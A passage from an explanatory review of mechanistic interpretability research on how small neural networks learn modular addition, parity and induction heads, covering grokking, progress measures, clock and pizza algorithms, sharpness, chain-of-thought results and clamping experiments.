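Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to test whether it uses these quantities, which the evidence above can't show. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other single frequency did no harm. Removing all frequencies except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for giving all 113 answers equal probability.

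They then replaced the scores with a formula, a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. With five fitted weights, it reproduced 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores, and its test loss was lower than the network's. This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for the base-conversion networks, whose output did not depend on the quotient that probes had decoded.

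### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues then looked for the algorithm at earlier checkpoints using two progress measures, a concept introduced by earlier work on the parity task. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only the constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies in the output scores, then measured the loss. A low value means the trigonometric algorithm already gives good answers when nothing interferes with it. To compute the excluded loss, they removed only those waves from the output scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. A low value means the network can answer the training pairs without the algorithm, which in practice means it has memorized them.

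In the network trained modulo 113, these measures divide training into three phases.

1. **Memorization (up to epoch 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss stays high. The network fits its examples without using the key frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test loss barely move, so from outside nothing seems to happen. But the excluded loss rises, because the network relies more and more on the key frequencies even for pairs it has memorized, and the restricted loss begins to fall.
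3. **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The test loss suddenly drops, along with the total size of the weights. The trigonometric circuit was already there, and what disappears now is the memorized material that had been distorting the scores on unseen pairs.

Weight decay may explain the change. Once the training loss is close to zero, it has little further effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The trigonometric circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours it. Nanda and colleagues tested this by reducing weight decay, which made the delay much longer. Without any regularization, their networks never grokked.

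Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, though, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. One proposal is that instabilities in the optimizer can have a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the sudden drop will come.

### Clocks and pizzas

The algorithm needs products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). Attention can compute them because it multiplies values from one input by weights that can depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network does without this ability. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to weight all positions equally. The ordinary-attention model they examined closely added angles as described above, a method they call the clock algorithm. Its fixed-attention counterpart used a different method,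 which they call the pizza algorithm.

The clock and pizza algorithms both start by placing the numbers on a circle, but the pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, with k = 1, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 206°. This is half of 411°, the sum of the two angles, so doubling it gives the angle of the number 1. The pair 0 and 1 has the same sum modulo 7, but its average lies in the opposite direction, at 26°. In general, the averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to double the angle and treat opposite points alike.

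Absolute values can do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also easy for an MLP to compute, because |x| is the sum of max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The resulting score for each candidate is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the length of the average, which is the method's weakness because a small error can change the answer when the average is short. The length is 0.62 for 3 and 5, but only 0.22 for 0 and 3, which are nearly opposite on the circle. A pizza network therefore also needs other frequencies, at which the two numbers are closer together.

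Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the fixed-attention network. When they reduced its number vectors to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles, the fixed-attention network got 91.4% of pairs right, while the ordinary network got all of them.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also tested networks whose attention ranged gradually from fixed to fully learned. One-layer networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. All of the networks scored 100%, so accuracy did not show which algorithm a network had learned.

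Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had clearly circular number vectors, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The cut-off for "circular" was strict, so some of the others may have been nearly circular. But some had number vectors that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

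### Whether there is one algorithm

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed a single algorithm that covers more than addition. It applies to groups, which are sets whose elements combine by fixed rules, such as permutations carried out one after another. Under their proposal, networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

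*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues then analyzed the same kind of network, trained on permutations under identical conditions, and concluded that it used a different algorithm. Stander's team found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. In addition modulo 6, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets.

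McCracken and colleagues try to reconcile these findings with a looser description, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the number must be 10 because only 10 is in both.

A prime modulus such as 7 has no cosets of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. In the table of scores for 3 + 5, the numbers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 for frequency k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 for k = 2, so only 1 is in both sets. On this view, the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of finding the overlap between approximate cosets.

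McCracken and colleagues prove that, if each neuron follows a single sine wave and the frequencies are random, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the right answer a good lead. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that four frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead above a tenth of the right answer's score. As the proposal predicts, the number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs grew logarithmically with the modulus. An exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned number vectors, which uses every available frequency.

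Much of this dispute is about how much detail an algorithm should specify. The abstract version predicts how many frequencies to expect, but not which pairs will be difficult for a network, which the pizza formula does predict. The clock and the pizza are therefore still different algorithms for anyone trying to predict a particular network's errors. The networks without circular vectors are a harder problem for the claim of universality, though some may turn out to fit it, because sine waves of different frequencies can also trace looping curves.

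### How each neuron settles on a frequency

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied where the frequencies come from. It used a simpler network, with one layer of 512 hidden neurons and no attention, mostly trained on all the pairs modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weights formed a cosine wave over the numbers, α·cos(wa + φ), and its output weights formed another at the same frequency, β·cos(wc + ψ). The output wave's phase shift, ψ, was twice the input wave's, φ.

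The algebra is easiest for a neuron that squares its input. On a and b, it receives α·cos(wa + φ) + α·cos(wb + φ). Squaring this gives a wave in a + b with phase 2φ, which is why the output phase has to double. Multiplied by the output weights, the neuron's contribution to the score of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the clock's score, and the other two are errors. Only the errors depend on φ, so neurons with different phases can cancel one another's errors. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to cancel them exactly. In the trained network, the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle.

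The factor in front still depends on a − b, much as in the pizza algorithm. He et al. prove that if every frequency is equally represented, this factor leaves two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For example, when a = 3 and b = 5 modulo 7, the true peak is at 1 and the false peaks are at 6 and 3.

Their networks used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of squaring the input. ReLU equals half of x plus half of |x|, and balanced phases cancel the x term. He et al. checked this by swapping the function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x² in place of ReLU, but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 numbers.

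Before training, each neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies, each with its own magnitudes α and β and its own mismatch D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, the frequencies hardly affect one another, and each grows approximately according to

dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D and dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D.

Growth is fastest when D is zero, and training pushes D towards zero. Larger magnitudes also grow faster, so small advantages become large ones. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron both have D = 0 and α = √2·β, but β starts at 1 for one and 0.8 for the other. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown less than fivefold. The first now dominates the neuron only because its random starting weights were larger.

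He and colleagues prove parts of this account and support the rest with experiments.

| Claim | Basis | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons together pick out the right sum | Proof | Squaring neurons; equal magnitudes; exactly balanced phases and frequencies |
| A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it, and its phases align | Proof, for early training | Squaring neurons; all pairs in training; tiny starting weights; infinitely small steps |
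| The frequency with the smallest mismatch wins | Proof, with high probability | As above, but with many frequencies of equal starting magnitude |
| A larger starting magnitude also helps | Growth equations and simulations | Small starting weights |
| ReLU networks develop single frequencies and balanced phases | Experiments | Enough neurons and successful training |
| Weight decay drives the later stages of grokking | Experiments | Modulo 23, with 75% of pairs in training |

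The proof of phase alignment also ignores small approximation errors. A bigger limitation is that squaring neurons train badly in practice, because a few of them grow much faster than the rest. The proofs therefore describe a network that is impractical to train, and the main reason to apply them to ReLU networks is that the results look similar.

To study grokking, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs for testing. The network first memorized the rest, and its test accuracy reached about 70% before it had really generalized. Because the network treats a + b and b + a identically, it got a test pair right if the mirror image was in the training set, and it got all the others wrong. The leading frequency in each neuron then kept growing while weight decay removed the weaker ones, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main remaining force,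 and test accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not use the key frequencies during memorization, whereas He and colleagues found that each neuron's leading frequency was already emerging by then, mixed with noise. The two studies used different architectures and amounts of data, so both descriptions may be right. They agree that weight decay is responsible for most of the final cleanup.

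### The same circuit inside a larger task

In these experiments, the network had to learn only addition. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) made addition one step in a longer problem. A two-layer transformer received sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19" and had to give the sum modulo 59, here 36. Either operand could be a number or a variable. About 30% of the number pairs never appeared in training in any form, so if 1 + 3 was left out, c + 3 was also left out whenever c was 1. Some variables also never appeared in certain positions in the sum.

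The network got 99.4% of the held-out pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions. The first layer copies each variable's identity to the number assigned to it, and copies the operands to the equals sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose variable matches an operand, using a variant of a copying circuit known as an induction head. The MLP then adds the two numbers.

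Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors entering the MLP to check whether the network adds variables and plain numbers in the same way. The vectors were almost identical for "3 + 4" and for a sum of variables standing for 3 and 4. When the researchers extracted the addition circuit and gave it numbers directly, it got 99.94% of all pairs right. The neuron they compared with theory responded in the expected cosine pattern. So the network had learned addition once and used it for both kinds of operand, which explains how it could handle combinations it had never seen.

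The network first learned to add plain numbers, in about 5,000 steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the attention pattern that looks up variables formed. The last improvement came around step 15,000. Until then, the network had failed when the variable b was in a position it had never occupied in training, because attention from the equals sign to b was too weak there.

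Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in only one run, though a second run showed similar jumps at different times. They also prove, for a simplified model, that a single training step on sums with one variable can create the matching pattern in the second layer. The proof assumes that the first layer and the addition circuit are already in place, so it doesn't explain why addition comes first. To generalize, the network needed at least a quarter of all number pairs in its training data, and about one sum of two variables for every five sums of plain numbers.

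## Parity: gradual learning that the loss does not show

The parity of a set of bits is their sum modulo 2, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In sparse parity, the label is the parity of only k of the n input bits, and the learner must identify those k bits from labelled examples. The rule is simple, so most of the difficulty is in finding the bits.

### Why a partly correct guess doesn't help

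If we write a 0 bit as +1 and a 1 bit as −1, the parity is the product of the relevant bits. With k = 2, the label is x₁x₂, which is +1 when the two bits match and −1 when they differ. Each bit equals the label in two of the four possible cases, so either bit alone predicts the label no better than chance, although together they determine it.

The same holds for larger k. A learner that guesses the wrong set of bits is right exactly half the time, even if only one of its bits is wrong. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and accuracy does not show which of the wrong ones are close. Gradient descent therefore gets very little information about which bits matter.

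A couple of dozen random examples are usually enough to identify the right set, because each one rules out about half of the wrong sets. But any method that learns only from noisy averages over many examples, as gradient descent normally does, needs on the order of nᵏ such averages. A method that handles examples individually can avoid this, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits count, and about n equations reveal the set. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) therefore adds random errors to the labels to get a hard problem. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that no efficient method exists when there are enough such errors.

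### Progress during the plateau

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary networks can learn sparse parity. The experiments trained MLPs with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions, small transformers, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. The inputs had 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant, and every training step used fresh random examples. Given a suitable learning rate, every architecture solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. The transformers and the narrowest MLPs also needed batches of at least 16 examples.

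On these small problems, training time grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, not far from the theoretical minimum. The exponent increased for larger n, so this scaling does not hold indefinitely. In most runs, the loss and accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then improved quickly.

Three results are evidence against this being a random search that suddenly succeeds, although it looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed in the first few steps, but none of a million runs did. Runs that shared their starting weights took similar times to learn, even when they saw different examples. A random search would also be proportionally faster in wider networks, because more neurons would be searching in parallel, but the time levelled off as width increased.

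Meanwhile, the weights moved steadily. Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose throughout the plateau in a way that random drift does not explain, and it followed a different pattern when they trained a network on pure noise. The weights on the relevant bits gradually diverged from the others, and the loss began to fall only once these weights were larger than all the rest. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, this measure can be computed without knowing the mechanism the trained network ends up using.

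### Where the signal comes from

No single bit correlates with the label, but a neuron combines many bits, which gives gradient descent a signal to amplify. Suppose the label is x₁x₂ and a single ReLU neuron sums five bits, each with weight 1. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1. With the simplest loss, the negative of the label times the output, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of label × bit, where inputs that leave the neuron inactive count as zero.

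For the first bit, label × bit is x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, and the average over all 32 inputs is 6/32, or 0.19. For the third bit, the product is x₁x₂x₃, and the average is −2/32, or −0.06. The two relevant weights therefore grow while the other three shrink slightly, even though this neuron cannot compute parity by itself.

In general, label × bit is a product of k − 1 bits if the bit is relevant and k + 1 bits if it is not. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap and show that it shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. They prove that MLPs can learn sparse parity by using this gap, but the proof requires an even k, starting weights of +1 or −1, and batches of around nᵏ examples. In their experiments, training often succeeded even with batches of one example.

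A steady signal still has to produce a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. They explain this with a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each covering a separate group of bits with one relevant bit in it. Only the relevant weights change on average. If they all start at 1, each one, v, grows according to

dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 3, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Suppose each group has 101 bits. The 100 irrelevant bits, whose weights stay at 1, typically add noise of about 10 to the sum, so v has to be well above 10 for reliable answers. At t = 0.5, v is 2 and the network is wrong more than 49% of the time. At t = 0.9, v is 10 and the error is about a third. At t = 0.97, v is above 30 and the error is below 1%. So v grows throughout training, but almost all of the drop in error comes near the end.

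### A small subnetwork takes over

Sparse parity also produces grokking when the training set is fixed and fairly small. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied this in an MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons, using 40-bit inputs, three relevant bits and 1,000 training examples. Test accuracy eventually jumped from near chance to 100%.

At each point in training, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and found the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that could reproduce the whole network's predictions. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Shortly before the jump, the weights of these neurons began to grow rapidly, while those of the remaining neurons slowly decayed. They describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork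 that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalizes. They consider the growth a likely cause of the jump, but did not test this by limiting that growth during training.

Three bits have eight possible combinations, so a network can compute their parity with eight neurons, one for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a solution with six neurons, and they suspect that the trained networks use variants of these two designs. The only evidence for this is that the neuron counts match. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs produced it.

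### Parity over the whole input

Transformers struggle to learn parity on long inputs even when every bit counts and there is no hidden set to find. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would flip the answer. Averaged over all five-bit inputs, sensitivity is 1 for "report the first bit", 1.875 for a majority vote and 5 for parity. For inputs of n bits, the average grows only as √n for a majority vote but equals n for parity. Sparse parity has a sensitivity of k however long the input is, so its difficulty has a different source.

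Flipping any one bit flips the parity, and a transformer has trouble being this sensitive because attention averages over positions. In an even average over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit barely changes the result. The network can magnify the difference with very large weights or with layer normalization, a rescaling step that divides a vector by its own spread. A network that relies on layer normalization for this is very fragile, because a small change in the weights can greatly reduce the magnification. If the spread is 0.001, differences are magnified a thousandfold, but if a small weight change raises the spread to 0.011, the magnification drops to about 91.

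Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness, which they define as the average squared change in the output when a small random nudge is added to the weights. For a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of ±1, they prove that as inputs get longer, the sharpness is at least

(average sensitivity)/n,

minus a term that is tiny in wide networks. For parity, this ratio is 1 at every length. That is as large an error as always answering 0, and on long enough inputs even an arbitrarily small nudge causes it. For a majority vote or the first bit, the ratio approaches zero, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

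Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs per length and function. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, while for the less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When transformers learned parity on 25-bit inputs, sharpness increased steeply just as the loss fell to zero.

A transformer can still compute parity. Chiang and Cholak built one by hand using layer normalization, after an earlier proof by Hahn had ruled it out for two simplified kinds of attention. But they could not get training to find that solution. Hahn and Rofin's theorem helps explain why, since the working weights lie in a tiny region surrounded by weights that fail. It also suggests why networks that learn parity on short inputs tend to fail on longer ones.

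It is less certain that this sharpness makes parity hard to learn. The theorem describes the loss landscape in the limit of very long inputs but does not analyze how gradient descent moves through it. It also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and not the decoders used for most language models.

### Writing down the running parity

All this applies to networks that answer in a single forward pass. A network that writes intermediate steps can keep a running parity instead. For the input 1011, it does the following:

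| Bit read | Previous running parity | New running parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a transformer writes out the running parity after each bit, each new value depends only on the current bit and the previous value, so its sensitivity is 2 at any input length. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these steps, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

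Written steps also make the relevant bits easier to find. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one relevant bit turns a three-bit parity into an easier two-bit one. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a much stronger result for parities whose k relevant bits are a fixed fraction of the d input bits. They split the calculation into a tree of k − 1 steps, which multiplies pairs of relevant bits, then pairs of those products, and so on. During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps as input for each new one (teacher forcing). With this training, a single gradient step on slightly more than d² examples is enough to learn any such parity almost perfectly when d is large.

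This is because each step is now a two-bit parity with its own label. The product of that label and the two values it depends on is always 1, while the product with any other pair averages near 0, so the right pair stands out immediately in the gradient.

The network in the proof is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one layer and one attention head, attention depends only on position, and a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their product. The network only has to learn where to attend.

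Kim and Suzuki also prove that learning from final answers alone is hard. With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough, but with d^(11+ε) examples, where ε is a small positive number, the theorem rules out success only within about d^(ε/4) steps. The theorem also assumes an adversary can add small errors to the gradients, and the errors in ordinary training may be less harmful.

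In these experiments, the network had to find 32 relevant bits among 64. Trained on final answers alone, it stayed at chance for all 350 epochs, and extra layers did not help. It also failed to get the final answer when it learned the intermediate steps from its own earlier outputs, because mistakes in one step caused mistakes in the next. It succeeded with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones became informative. So the network needed both intermediate steps and training that kept errors from spreading.

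Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* by deriving an upper bound on the test error for whole-input parity. The bound grows linearly with input length if the network writes its steps and exponentially if it does not. It assumes that training finds weights at least as small and as flat as those of their hand-built network. An exponential upper bound also does not prove that the actual error is large.

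Once a network has learned to write the steps, it may depend on them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine long sequences of group elements, a family of tasks that includes parity. Networks trained with written steps solved every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the steps were erased. For some groups, theory predicts that without written steps, any transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail on long enough inputs. This prediction does not apply to parity, because shallow circuits that can count can compute it.

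Written steps can also help train a network that no longer writes them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first show the network every step in the tree, then replace one level of the tree with blanks at each stage of training. With eight relevant bits, the first layer learns to multiply pairs of bits, the second learns to multiply those products, and the third produces the answer. They prove that the trained network finds the parity in a single forward pass, and that the number of training examples grows only polynomially with input length. The proof relies on a specially designed attention pattern, weights rounded to whole numbers, and blank positions that store the intermediate products. For k relevant bits, the network needs log₂ k layers, or five layers for 32 bits.

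## Induction heads: how copying from context is learned, in small models and in pretraining

Parity and modular addition are tasks that researchers choose for study, but language models learn to copy from context by training on ordinary text. If a story mentions Mira Voss and "Mira" later appears again, "Voss" is a good guess for the next word, even if the two names never appeared together in the training data. A language model can make this guess with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

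### How two heads copy a token

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A. An induction circuit predicts B in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position copies the identity of the token before it. The vector at B now contains both "this is B" and "A came before".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A computes a query that matches any key containing "A came before". B's position has such a key, so the head attends to it.
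3. The head copies "this is B" to the position of the second A, which raises the logit for B.

A one-layer model can't do this. In the first layer, a head's match score depends only on the two tokens it compares. Picking out B requires the information that A came before it, which B's vector doesn't yet contain.

The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works on random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by showing a model the same random string twice, since the model can't have memorised it. A head qualifies if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that came next in the first copy and makes the model more likely to predict it. Whether the model can copy strings longer than any in training is a separate question of length generalization.

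### A jump early in training

In-context learning means using the text in the prompt to make better predictions, without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. It then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and was much the same for models of very different sizes.

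Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also had a visible bump there, the only point where its decline did not steadily slow. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions also fit how induction heads work. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions and an induction head would predict it again.

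So far this is a correlation, and apart from a few small models trained on other data, all the models saw the same text in the same order. Ablating the heads at the end of training would not settle the matter either. As Barez and colleagues point out, that test shows only that the finished model needs the heads, not that their formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. They replaced each key vector with a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

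new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. A single head can now match on the token before the one it attends to. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The result is most convincing for small models, where the change made the biggest difference.

Ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction was the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their full-scale models. They rated the evidence as follows.

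| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The mechanistic evidence for large models consists of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that passed the random-token test also matched more abstract patterns. One attended from a sentence in one language to the word that should come next in an earlier translation. Another matched lines that followed the same template and put about 65% of its attention on correct earlier lines. These heads show that induction can extend beyond literal copying, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

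In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training example strengthened the induction heads in four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They then retrained the models, either blocking the weight updates from the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total) or repeating those examples. Blocking them delayed the heads' formation and repeating them sped it up, while doing the same to random examples made little difference. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg".

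In-context learning, on Olsson and colleagues' measure, changed along with the heads. This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but repetitive text could also train other components that use context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders are possible. The influential examples affected the speed of learning more than its outcome. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all conditions, and they kept growing even when Chen and colleagues blocked 95% of the examples in the critical window.

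### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigated why the ability to copy from context appears so suddenly, using a transformer that takes about seven minutes to train on a laptop. Each training sequence contains a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to give that character's label, so the answer to "A 0 B 1 A" is 0. The labels come from a set of five and change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network can't memorise which label belongs to which character.

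The network had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Its accuracy first stalled at 50%. By then it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not how to tell which one was correct. Then the loss fell abruptly, accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads formed in the second layer. The network also did well on characters it had never seen and on new pairs of labels.

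Several heads did the same job. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Ablating heads one at a time would therefore have made each of them look unimportant, even though the network still got 98% right with only the strongest head left in the second layer. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in that layer, each of the eight could learn the task, but more slowly than the full set.

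It is hard to predict which heads will form an induction circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied a network of three layers with one head each, in which any two heads can form the circuit. It found no simple way to predict which pair would do so from the sizes of the random starting weights. In modular addition, by contrast, a network is more likely to use a frequency that starts with a larger magnitude.

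To find out what causes the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which holds chosen activations at the values a perfect component would produce throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. Unlike a progress measure, clamping changes what the other parts have to learn, so it can test whether one part delays another. Copying weights from a trained network is less reliable because different networks store the same information in different directions. A second layer learned at very different speeds depending on which run its first layer came from.

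A toy model shows why the method works. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but three numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose a network has to make the product abc equal 1, with the loss

L = ½(1 − abc)².

Under gradient descent, a changes at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

and b and c follow the same pattern. If all three start at 0.1, then bc is only 0.01 and learning is very slow. It takes about 8 units of time for them to reach 0.5, and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. Getting from 0.5 to 0.9 takes just 1.4 units, and the loss drops to 0.04. If we clamp b and c at 1, a grows 90 times as fast at the start and the loss follows a smooth exponential curve. The parity example had a similar growth equation, since there, too, several small quantities multiplied one another.

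A plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss may mean that several unfinished parts depend on one another. If the curve becomes smooth when only one part is left to learn, there is no sign that this part contains further interacting parts. Singh and colleagues applied this test to a network with one active head in the second layer.

| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | Loss curve |
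|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Nearly the whole circuit | Similar to the full run |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
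| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

The circuit has three interacting parts: the first layer passes each token's identity forward, the induction head matches the repeated character, and the same head copies the label to the output. Researchers had previously focused on the first two parts and often assumed that copying was easy.

How long copying took to learn affected the timing of the drop. Adding more kinds of character to the data delayed the drop in the full network because matching took longer to learn, though copying did not. Adding more possible labels also delayed it, but this time because copying took much longer, with no slowdown in matching. Progress measures computed from ordinary checkpoints would not have shown these separate effects, because copying also appears suddenly when the other parts are developing alongside it.

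The clamps had side effects. The first-layer clamp, for instance, made the task slightly easier by giving the second layer its two kinds of information separately instead of added together. The experiment also used a tiny network with one task, so its explanation is well tested for that network's drop and plausible for the bump in language models.

### When a simpler solution comes first

Singh and colleagues' network stalled on a partial solution, choosing at random between the two labels in its context. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found two such stages in transformers trained on Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a different chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

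At first the networks gave every symbol the same probability. Then they predicted symbols according to how often each had occurred in the sequence, and finally they switched rapidly to counting pairs. The sequence 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0, for example, contains four of each symbol, so single-symbol counts give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. But the sequence ends in 0, and every earlier 0 was followed by a 1, so pair counts predict a 1. An induction head can compute such predictions by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier 0, because the average it copies then reflects how often each symbol came next.

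Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the single-symbol solution, a useful halfway point that parity lacks, may delay the pair solution. Naomi Saphra described a related problem to Quanta Magazine, saying that an easy task early in training does serious harm at larger scale. When she trained networks on social media text, a natural approach was to start with newspaper text, which is tidier.

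*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and did not examine how robust the model is to changes in the distribution of chains. The stages they reported may differ when a network sees the same limited set of chains repeatedly.

### Heads that represent a task

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean handling a new case of a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, which is a narrower sense than a falling loss. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model should answer "dry". Literal copying cannot produce this answer because "dry" does not appear in the prompt.

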